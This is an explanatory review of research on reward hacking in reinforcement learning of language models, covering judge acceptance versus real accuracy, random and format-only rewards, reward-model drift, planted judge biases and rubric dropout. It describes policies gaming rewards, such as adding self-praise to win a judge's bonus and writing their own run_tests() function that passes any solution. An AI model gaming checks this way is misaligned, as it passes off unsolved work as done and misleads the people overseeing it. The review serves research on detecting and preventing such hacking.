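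| Checkpoint | Judge acceptance | Change | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 30% | |
| 1 | 56% | +6 | 31% | +1 |
| 2 | 58% | +2 | 32% | +1 |
| 3 | 64% | +6 | 35% | +3 |
| 4 | 66% | +2 | 38% | +3 |
| 5 | 72% | +6 | 40% | +2 |
| 6 | 74% | +2 | 42% | +2 |

The correlation of 0.98 between acceptance and accuracy is not strong evidence that one drives the other, because accuracy also has a correlation of 0.99 with the checkpoint number, which has no effect on it. The changes in acceptance and accuracy between checkpoints have a correlation of exactly zero. Accuracy rises by an average of 2 points whether acceptance rises by 6 points or by 2.

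Comparing changes removes the shared trend, but it requires precise measurements. An accuracy score based on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, which would be large enough to hide the changes in the table. Comparing changes also misses delayed effects. Repeating the run with several random seeds helps because the researcher can then check whether the runs in which acceptance rose most also produced the most accurate policies.

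The most informative test is to replace the reward and keep everything else the same. If accuracy rises just as much when the reward is random or depends only on format, the judge's verdicts did not cause the rise. The LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiments included such a control, a run with a format-only reward.

### Rising approval without more right answers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which Wang released in October 2026, shows that the early rise can be misleading. Wang fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Wang then trained them with GRPO against eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 policy–judge pairs, or cells, each with two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps. The judge read the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and the reward was the judge's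 confidence that the final answer was correct.

The table shows six of the cells and two control runs that used the answer key as the reward. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on 200 problems not used in training.

| Reward from | Policy | Held-out answers the judge accepts, start to step 150 | Held-out accuracy, start to step 150 | Accuracy of training answers, start to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.02 | 0.22, no rise |
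| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.09 | 0.22 to 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.72 |
| Answer key | 0.5B | – | 0.33 to 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.47 |
| Answer key | 1.5B | – | 0.61 to 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.75 |

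Acceptance rose in all 11 cells where Wang recorded it, but average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any cell, and it fell under the weaker judges. With 200 problems, 0.04 is about one standard error. Single runs gained as much as 0.085, so the experiment does not rule out small real improvements.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted mostly contained ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. In one, the policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82. Wang examined 220 accepted answers that an automatic check had marked wrong. In 127, the first error was choosing the wrong thing to calculate, and in 54 it was an arithmetic slip.

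### Greedy and sampled answers

The last column of the table rises in nearly every row, but held-out accuracy does not. A researcher who watched only the training log would have seen reward and accuracy rise together and concluded that the judge was working.

Most of the difference comes from how the policy generates its answers. During training, the policy samples at temperature 1, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. For the held-out test, Wang used greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks the most probable token. Sharpening raises accuracy under sampling but not under greedy decoding.

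Suppose a policy's most common answer is right on 6 of 10 problems. On each problem, it gives that answer 30% of the time, and all its other answers are wrong. Training then raises the rate to 90% on every problem without changing which answer is most common.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of sampled answers | 18% | 54% |
| Problems solved at least once in four samples | 46% | 60% |
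| Accuracy of the favourite answer | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy in the training log triples, but the policy still cannot solve the other four problems. Greedy decoding only approximates the bottom row, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer.

To test this, Wang decoded the same held-out problems at temperature 1 and greedily at step 50. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy at temperature 1 had risen by 0.13 for the smaller policy and 0.23 for the larger one. Greedy accuracy had changed by 0.004 and 0.035, neither distinguishable from zero. Wang found the same result in two other cells where training accuracy was rising.

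The share of problems solved at least once in four samples rose too, by 0.10 and 0.20, which Wang had not expected. As the invented example shows, sharpening can cause such a rise without any new ability. But the larger policy may also have learned a little that greedy decoding did not reveal, because its sampled accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on problems that greedy decoding got wrong.

At step 50, the runs with the answer key also showed mostly sharpening, so an early rise in training accuracy is not a sign of a bad judge. By step 150, the larger policy's greedy accuracy with the answer key had risen by 0.054 on a larger set of 500 problems, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.096. A correct reward eventually improved this policy, while the judges produced no detectable gain. The smaller policy gained 0.022 with the answer key, which is within the noise. Since even a perfect reward did not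 detectably help the smaller policy, its flat accuracy under the judges is little evidence about their quality.

### Which judges were fooled most

Wang measured each judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

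Wang measured how thoroughly a judge was fooled by how far its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose towards 100% during training. The threshold for acceptance was set so that the judge accepted 80% of the starting policy's right answers. The Qwen 7B judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47% late in the run, which is 37% of the possible rise. For the Qwen 3B judge, the figure was 82%. The rank correlation of −0.69 mentioned under the second view is between this measure and AUC.

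The 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it should be wider because the cells share policies and judges. AUC also leaves a lot unexplained. The Llama 8B and OLMo-2 7B judges had nearly equal AUCs with the smaller policy (0.84 and 0.83) but moved 67% and 85% of the way.

Another possible explanation is that a judge takes longer to hack the further its ability exceeds the policy's. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this. In both, the judge was fooled sooner in the cell where it was further ahead of its policy, by a factor of 3.5 in one case. This contradicts the explanation, but 12 cells were too few to separate the effect of the ability gap statistically from that of AUC.

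All of this evidence comes from short runs with small policies, on one kind of problem, with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. It shows that the judge's approval and training accuracy can rise together while held-out accuracy stays flat, but not that this usually happens. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run with a much larger judge, held-out accuracy rose far more than it did under random rewards, so the judge's scores did contribute to that gain.

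### How much of the rise is formatting

A reward can rise through formatting alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for answering questions by searching for evidence. The first requires an exact match with the reference answer, the second gives partial credit for shared words, and the third also gives well-formed wrong answers at least 0.1. At the first measurement, all three policies matched the reference exactly on 4.5% to 4.8% of questions, but their average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. In a run with one seed, the policy trained with the third reward reached the highest reward but had the lowest peak rate of exact matches.

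Formatting can also raise measured accuracy. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice under the same recipe. One run rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded any answer in valid mathematical format, right or wrong. The two accuracy curves were nearly the same for about the first 15 steps, which produced roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then levelled off.

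They repeated the comparison with other models. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for format only | Share of the gain from format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
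| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

The exact shares are uncertain because one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, and a single problem on it moves the average by 1.1 points. The format reward may also have changed habits other than formatting, since Xin and colleagues found that answers became much less repetitive in the first 15 steps.

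Some of the apparent gain comes from a starting score that is too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template, which they had not been trained on. Much of the improvement during reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the accuracy it already had without the template.

A change in answer format can also make a policy look less accurate than it is. Some of Wang's policies stopped writing the marker that GSM8K uses before a final answer. In two runs of the smaller policy with the Qwen 7B judge, a strict checker that required the marker gave accuracies of 0.01 and 0.06 at step 150, while a lenient checker showed no decline.

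### When random rewards raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards, including a control reward that contained no information. They measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for matching the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
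| 1 for matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 1 with probability one half, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models given the random or wrong-answer rewards mostly stayed about the same or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, the rewards other than the answer key changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

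Random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO gives each answer a positive or negative advantage by chance and these advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Random updates would then tend to strengthen whatever the policy already does often.

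In this model, one such habit was writing Python code in its solutions, without being able to run it. Before training, 65% of answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Under random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for those without, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain.

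Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the habit directly. Making the Qwen model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but doing the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, the Qwen model stopped improving. But rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction still raised accuracy on MATH-500, so code cannot be the only habit involved.

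### Competing explanations for the random-reward gains

Wu and colleagues argue that the policy was recalling problems it had seen before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the problems from a benchmark released after it.

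They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, whereas random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. This is good evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for this model, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500, because the new problems were also of a different kind and the reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

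*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for the recall mechanism and identifies layers that seem to trigger it. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes the conclusion that the improvement came from recall, since a model that had learned to solve the question would show the same change.

Leaked problems cannot explain every case. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also obtained gains from random rewards with a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable. They also dispute the role of clipping. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned it off. Shao and colleagues saw no such improvement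 in their main runs without clipping, though their results varied greatly with the random seed.

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of a group's G answers are right, a correct reward gives the right answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average, so on average no useful signal remains to learn from. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. The formula may help explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but it does not explain why they improve.

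The newest experiments use synthetic arithmetic to avoid the leakage problem. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. In the version saved at the end of the main stage, 500 steps with correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. In the version saved shortly into the next stage, which used more selective data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

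Most of the gain in that average comes from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three of them. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported a large gain or none, which may be why earlier papers disagree.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Random rewards still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The policy cannot have learned arithmetic from questions that contained none, so training must have brought out something it could already do. Mao and colleagues suggest that this ability could be as superficial as a better way of producing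 answers.

The cause is still unsettled. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination, useful habits and lucky seeds could each contribute in different models. An early gain on an old benchmark, in one run of a Qwen model, is therefore almost no evidence that the policy learned anything from the judge.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues give better evidence that correct rewards can add ability. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a higher average reward on the new arithmetic problems than the starting model earned with the best of 16 attempts. Sharpening alone would be unlikely to produce that result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass the best-of-16 mark, so the result depends on the starting model.

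### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No single study has compared correct, format-only and judge rewards. Xin and colleagues compared correct rewards with format-only ones, and Wang compared correct rewards with judges. A better experiment would train the same starting policy separately with each of these three rewards and with a random reward, using the same prompts, settings and number of steps.

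Each condition would need several seeds, and the results would include every run. The held-out problems should be newer than the policy's training data. At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure greedy accuracy, accuracy at temperature 1 and the share of problems solved at least once in many samples, using a checker that accepts correct answers in any format.

| Main source of the early rise | Expected result |
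|---|---|
| Formatting | The format-only run matches the others early on, and a strict checker shows much larger gains than a lenient one |
| Sharpening | Accuracy at temperature 1 rises, but greedy accuracy and the share solved in many samples hardly change |
| Learning from the judge | The judge run beats the format-only and random runs in greedy accuracy and approaches the run with correct rewards |

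The checkpoints should start within the first 15 steps, when Xin and colleagues saw most of the gain, and continue past step 150, by which point Wang's larger policy had begun to benefit from correct rewards. The test set should also be larger than those in most existing studies. With 500 problems and two seeds, Wang could measure a gain to within about 0.04. Halving that margin would take about 2,000 problems, and more seeds if the runs vary as much as those of Mao and colleagues.

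## Why the two scores part later in training

A fixed reward model gives an answer the same score at step 1,000 as at step 1. If its scores are a good guide early in a run and a bad one later, the cause must be a change in the policy's answers.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which lead to different predictions. The first is that the reward model learned from the starting policy's answers, so it becomes less accurate as the policy's answers change. The second is that the reward model had a flaw from the start, but the policy needed many samples to find it. The third is that the policy overfits, learning behaviour that works on its training prompts but fails on others.

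| | Unfamiliar answers | A flaw that the policy finds | Overfitting to training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on current answers | Falls gradually as the policy moves away from its start | Holds steady, then drops as the shortcut spreads | Need not change |
| Timing | At a similar KL divergence in repeated runs | Varies between runs, and comes earlier with more sampling | After the policy has seen the same prompts several times |
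| Training and held-out prompts | Gold reward falls on both | Gold reward falls on both | Gold reward falls only on held-out prompts, and the proxy reward probably falls there too |

Unfamiliar answers and hidden flaws in the reward model are hard to tell apart, because both lower its accuracy on the policy's current answers. If the cause is a hidden flaw, the reward model already misjudged such answers when the starting policy occasionally gave them.

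The gold reward falls only when the answers that the reward model prefers are usually worse. If proxy scores become unrelated to quality, the gold reward stalls, so lower reward-model accuracy is not enough to make performance fall.

### Accuracy on the policy's newest answers

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tracked a reward model's accuracy during training. In four of their tasks, a formula gives the exact gold reward. In one, the policy writes about 50 words and earns a point for each of 30 target words it includes. They trained a reward model on 50,000 labelled pairs of answers, then kept it fixed. The reward model ranked pairs of the policy's new answers, and DPO trained the policy on those rankings.

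The fixed model's accuracy on these new pairs generally fell during training, most clearly on the word task and a task with arithmetic expressions. At some points it was about 50%, no better than guessing.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model that started with 1,600 labelled pairs and received another 1,000 to 4,000 during the run, taken from the policy's latest answers. Its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes improved, so the newer pairs could still be ranked. The source of the labels seems to have mattered more than their number. The pairs may still have become harder to rank, since it is easier to tell a text with 2 target words from one with 9 than a text with 20 from one with 21. On a more realistic chat task, updating the reward model improved its accuracy by less.

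This experiment is old, and the policies in these four tasks had at most 1.3 billion parameters. It shows that a reward model can lose nearly all its accuracy on new answers, but not that it always does. The error of Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge, for instance, did not grow over 100 steps.

### Correcting the reward model for the shift

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the problem of unfamiliar answers as covariate shift. The inputs a model receives in use differ from those in training, but the correct output for each input stays the same.

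With unlimited data, covariate shift would not harm a reward model that could represent human preferences exactly. Real reward models are too simple to do this, so they fit some answers better than others, and the best fit depends on which answers are common in the training data. In the earlier example of extremal Goodhart, where quality peaks at 200 words, the best straight line slopes upwards for answers of 50 to 150 words and is flat for answers of 150 to 250 words. Once the policy's answers reach 200 words, the flat line would fit them better, but the reward model still uses the sloping line it learned from shorter answers.

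The usual remedy is to collect new labels. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. If annotators preferred answer A to answer B, the loss for that pair is

loss = −w × log P(A preferred to B)

w = (π(A) / π₁(A)) × (π(B) / π₁(B))

P is the Bradley–Terry probability, π(A) is the current policy's probability of writing A, and π₁(A) is the starting policy's. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair's weight is 1.5. With unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the same reward model as training on new comparisons collected from the current policy.

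With limited data, a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate. If both answers in a pair have become 20 times as likely, the pair's weight is 400. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the corrected model's error that is proportional to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. A maximum weight of 400 would therefore require 160,000 times as many pairs as a maximum weight of 1 to reach the same bound. Weighting also cannot help with kinds of answers that are missing from the dataset.

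They tested the method on language models by retraining the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also reset the value model and started measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. The table shows how often a larger gold reward model scored the policy's answer above the one in the dataset.

| Policy | Task | Standard training | Corrected reward model, three stages |
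|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B | Short chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Short chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the correction for covariate shift probably accounts for only part of them. In separate runs with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing only the starting point of the KL penalty raised the score to 67.5%, which is about two-thirds of the full method's gain.

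The weights were also very close to equal. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio of probabilities at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. No pair could have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that had become e^100 times less likely still had a weight of about 0.9. Stronger weighting did not work better. The ablations do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from switching to a freshly trained reward model with slightly different errors.

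The only direct evidence of falling accuracy in this work comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's current actions fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. Retraining with the full weights restored accuracy, and the policy ended close to the optimum. Covariate shift can therefore cause a decline, but the language-model results do not show how much of the decline in ordinary training it causes.

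### Planting a known flaw in the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows which flaws a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one deliberately. Their environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × bonus

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on instruction following and medical questions, planting one of four biases in each run. The clean reward was a judge's ordinary rubric score. The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer, such as a specific word or a sentence of self-praise, and 0 otherwise.

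They date the onset of reward hacking using the average gap between proxy and clean reward and the share of the highest-scoring answers that contain the feature, both averaged over five steps. They try 12 combinations of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share. For each combination, they find the first step at which both measures reach their thresholds, and they take the step that comes up most often as the onset.

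Six of the eight runs showed hacking. The odds ratio in the table describes how the feature related to good answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Specific words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
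| Instruction following | A fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Warm closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Specific words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Without a planted bias, the same training raised the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the medical score from 42.8 to 47.4. Every policy that exploited a bias did worse than the policy trained without one.

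The bonus for self-praise was the same size throughout training, so a self-praising answer would have earned it at step 1, but hacking did not begin until after step 450. An unchanging flaw can therefore make the two scores rise together for hundreds of steps and then diverge. The flaw also makes the judge less accurate on the policy's current answers once self-praise spreads, so falling accuracy alone is not evidence that the new answers are unfamiliar to the judge.

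### Why some flaws take longer to find

Wang and colleagues argue that when the scores begin to diverge depends on how closely the rewarded feature is associated with success at the task. Suppose 10% of good answers and 17% of poor answers contain self-praise, which gives an odds ratio of (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83), or 0.54. Training that favours good answers will then tend to reduce self-praise, which works against the bonus for it. If self-praise is equally common in good and poor answers, that opposing pressure disappears, and if it is more common in good ones, training that favours good answers also increases self-praise.

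Across the six runs, the odds ratio and the onset step have a rank correlation of −0.83, which is strong but based on very few runs. The order also held when the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0 instead of 0.5, although onset came earlier with a larger bonus. The odds ratio does not measure how common a feature is, and rarity probably matters too. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why two runs, one with warm phrases in instruction following and one with a fixed structure in medical answers, never showed hacking.

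Self-praise took longest to emerge and did the most damage in both tasks. This makes sense if a feature more common in poor answers pulls the policy towards poor answers once the bonus outweighs the clean reward. The same effect could also explain why performance falls instead of levelling off, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

How fast a shortcut spreads after onset seems to depend on how reliably the untrained policy can produce it. In five of the runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The fixed structure spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When prompted directly, the untrained policy produced this structure only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features.

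The planted flaws are simpler than most real ones. A bonus of 0.5 is large, and any answer with the right feature gets the full amount. The clean reward also comes from a language model, which has hidden biases of its own.

Wang and colleagues used the known onsets to test ways of detecting hacking. They gave an agent the training logs without the clean rewards or bonuses. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed at a shortcut, and searched for the step where it emerged. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined 16 checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six cases, whether or not it was given the proxy reward.

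### What brings onset forward or delays it

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied onset on a larger scale, with 325 training runs on programming problems. The runs covered 33 recipes, which differed in policy size (0.6 or 4 billion parameters), problem order, learning rate and number of answers per problem.

In most runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would check the policy's solution, but did not show its code. The policy could write its own version that accepted any solution, and it earned the full reward for passing either the real tests or its own. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers exploit this loophole.

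The reward is a program with a loophole, so the two scores can't have parted because a learned judge became less accurate on unfamiliar text. The point in training at which they parted still varied widely, even between repeated runs of the same recipe, as one would expect if the policy has to find the loophole by sampling.

Generating more answers per problem made the two scores diverge earlier in training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a loophole in the reward. A training step with 256 answers has a 23% chance of including at least one such answer, and a step with 1,024 answers has a 64% chance. Once one appears, training makes the policy more likely to exploit the loophole again.

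The initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking set in. A policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach the halfway mark than one that rarely did. How often the policy answers correctly also matters, because an exploit's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. If one of 16 answers exploits the loophole and the other 15 fail, the exploit gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight of those 15 are correct instead, its advantage is only +0.88.

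Presenting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems later in the run, when an exploit has few correct answers to compete with. They did not test this explanation separately.

Their main contribution is a simulator that predicts onset before a run begins. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other answer. At each step it draws simulated answers and updates the probabilities, including those for other problems. It learns the update rule from a few real runs.

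Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller policy, then used it to predict onset for eight new recipes with the larger policy. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of each recipe were used to predict the rest. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because its runs never reached onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

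They also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. The prompts, the loophole and the reward were unchanged, so the order of the problems alone can nearly double the time before hacking takes over. It is less clear how well this applies to learned judges, which usually have many small flaws instead of one large loophole.

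### A decline on medical questions

Overfitting is a plausible explanation when performance falls late in a run, and it was one possible reason for LLaVA-Critic-R1's late decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute a similar decline to overfitting on the rubrics rather than the prompts.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against rubrics that average about 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested it on the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench's hard subset, none of which were in the training data. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these test answers.

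The two scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, which exaggerates the fall. But the same experiment with science questions showed a much clearer decline, from 67.5% to about 46%.

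The policy had probably not memorised its training prompts. A full pass through the medical prompts took roughly 460 steps, and the gold score peaked about halfway through the first pass, before the policy had seen any prompt twice. The proxy score also kept rising on test prompts that the policy had never seen and whose criteria were not in its training rubrics. Memorisation alone would not have raised any judge's scores on those test prompts.

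Whatever the policy learned must therefore apply across prompts. Yang and colleagues point to generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur throughout the training rubrics. A policy can meet these criteria by using the same headings and lists in every answer, even if the answers have little content. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of such templates.

But the judge was also very lenient. At step 600, it accepted 81% of the medical criteria that the gold judge rejected, as calculated from the published pass rates. The policy may have overfitted to the rubrics, learned to exploit the judge's leniency, or both. Grading answers to the training prompts with the gold judge would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Yang and colleagues graded those answers only with the training judge.

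### Hiding some of the criteria

One remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. It is based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network cannot rely on any one part. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. Tests always use the full rubric.

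Suppose answer A beats its group's average by 6 points on one criterion, and answer B beats it by 1 point on each of six criteria. With the full rubric, both lead by 6 points. If dropout removes each criterion with a 50% chance, A's lead is either 6 or 0, while B's is usually between 2 and 4. Both leads average 3 points, so dropout does not change the average direction of learning, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But the signal for A is much noisier, which may slow the spread of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

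| Criteria removed | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores but reduced the later decline. On science questions, the gold score still fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with full rubrics. The benefit lasted through two full passes over the prompts. Part of the steep decline on science may come from truncation, because every late answer from the policy trained on full rubrics reached the length limit.

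Chance could account for most of the differences on medical questions, though probably not for the 7-point gain on science. Yang and colleagues ran only one setting twice, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with half the criteria removed. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the single run without dropout.

A shortcut can survive dropout if several criteria are nearly the same. With three such criteria and a 50% chance of removing each, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so they disappear half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six reported comparisons. However, the largest difference comes from the repeated setting, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

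Dropout also does not identify the cause of the decline, because it weakens the reward for any trick that depends on one criterion, whether the trick exploits a vague criterion or a judge that misreads a precise one.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

The first step would be to have a gold judge grade each checkpoint's answers to three sets of prompts: training prompts the policy has already seen, training prompts it has not reached yet, and prompts from another source. If the gold reward falls only on prompts the policy has not seen, the policy has memorised its training prompts. If it falls only on prompts from another source, the policy has overfitted to the style of the training prompts or their rubrics. A fall on all three would suggest that the problem is the judge used in training.

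To tell whether the judge had a flaw from the start or is misgrading late answers because they are unfamiliar, researchers need to check the starting policy's answers. Once they know what feature the overrated late answers share, they can look for it in a large sample from the starting policy. If it appears once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 examples. If the judge overrates those too, the flaw was there from the start. If it grades them correctly, the unfamiliar combination of features in the late answers is the more likely cause.

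Another test would be to train with different numbers of answers per prompt, repeating the run at each setting. If unfamiliar answers are the cause, the scores should part at about the same KL divergence in every run. Gao and colleagues found something similar with policies of two sizes, which peaked at nearly the same divergence. If the scores part only once the policy finds a flaw in the reward model, they should part at a lower divergence in runs with more answers per prompt, and the parting point should vary more between repeated runs of the same recipe.

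Tests of the judge's accuracy should also keep the difficulty of the pairs constant throughout training. Otherwise, the judge could look worse only because the policy's answers have become more alike. Researchers could avoid this by grouping pairs by the difference in their gold rewards and comparing accuracy within each group.

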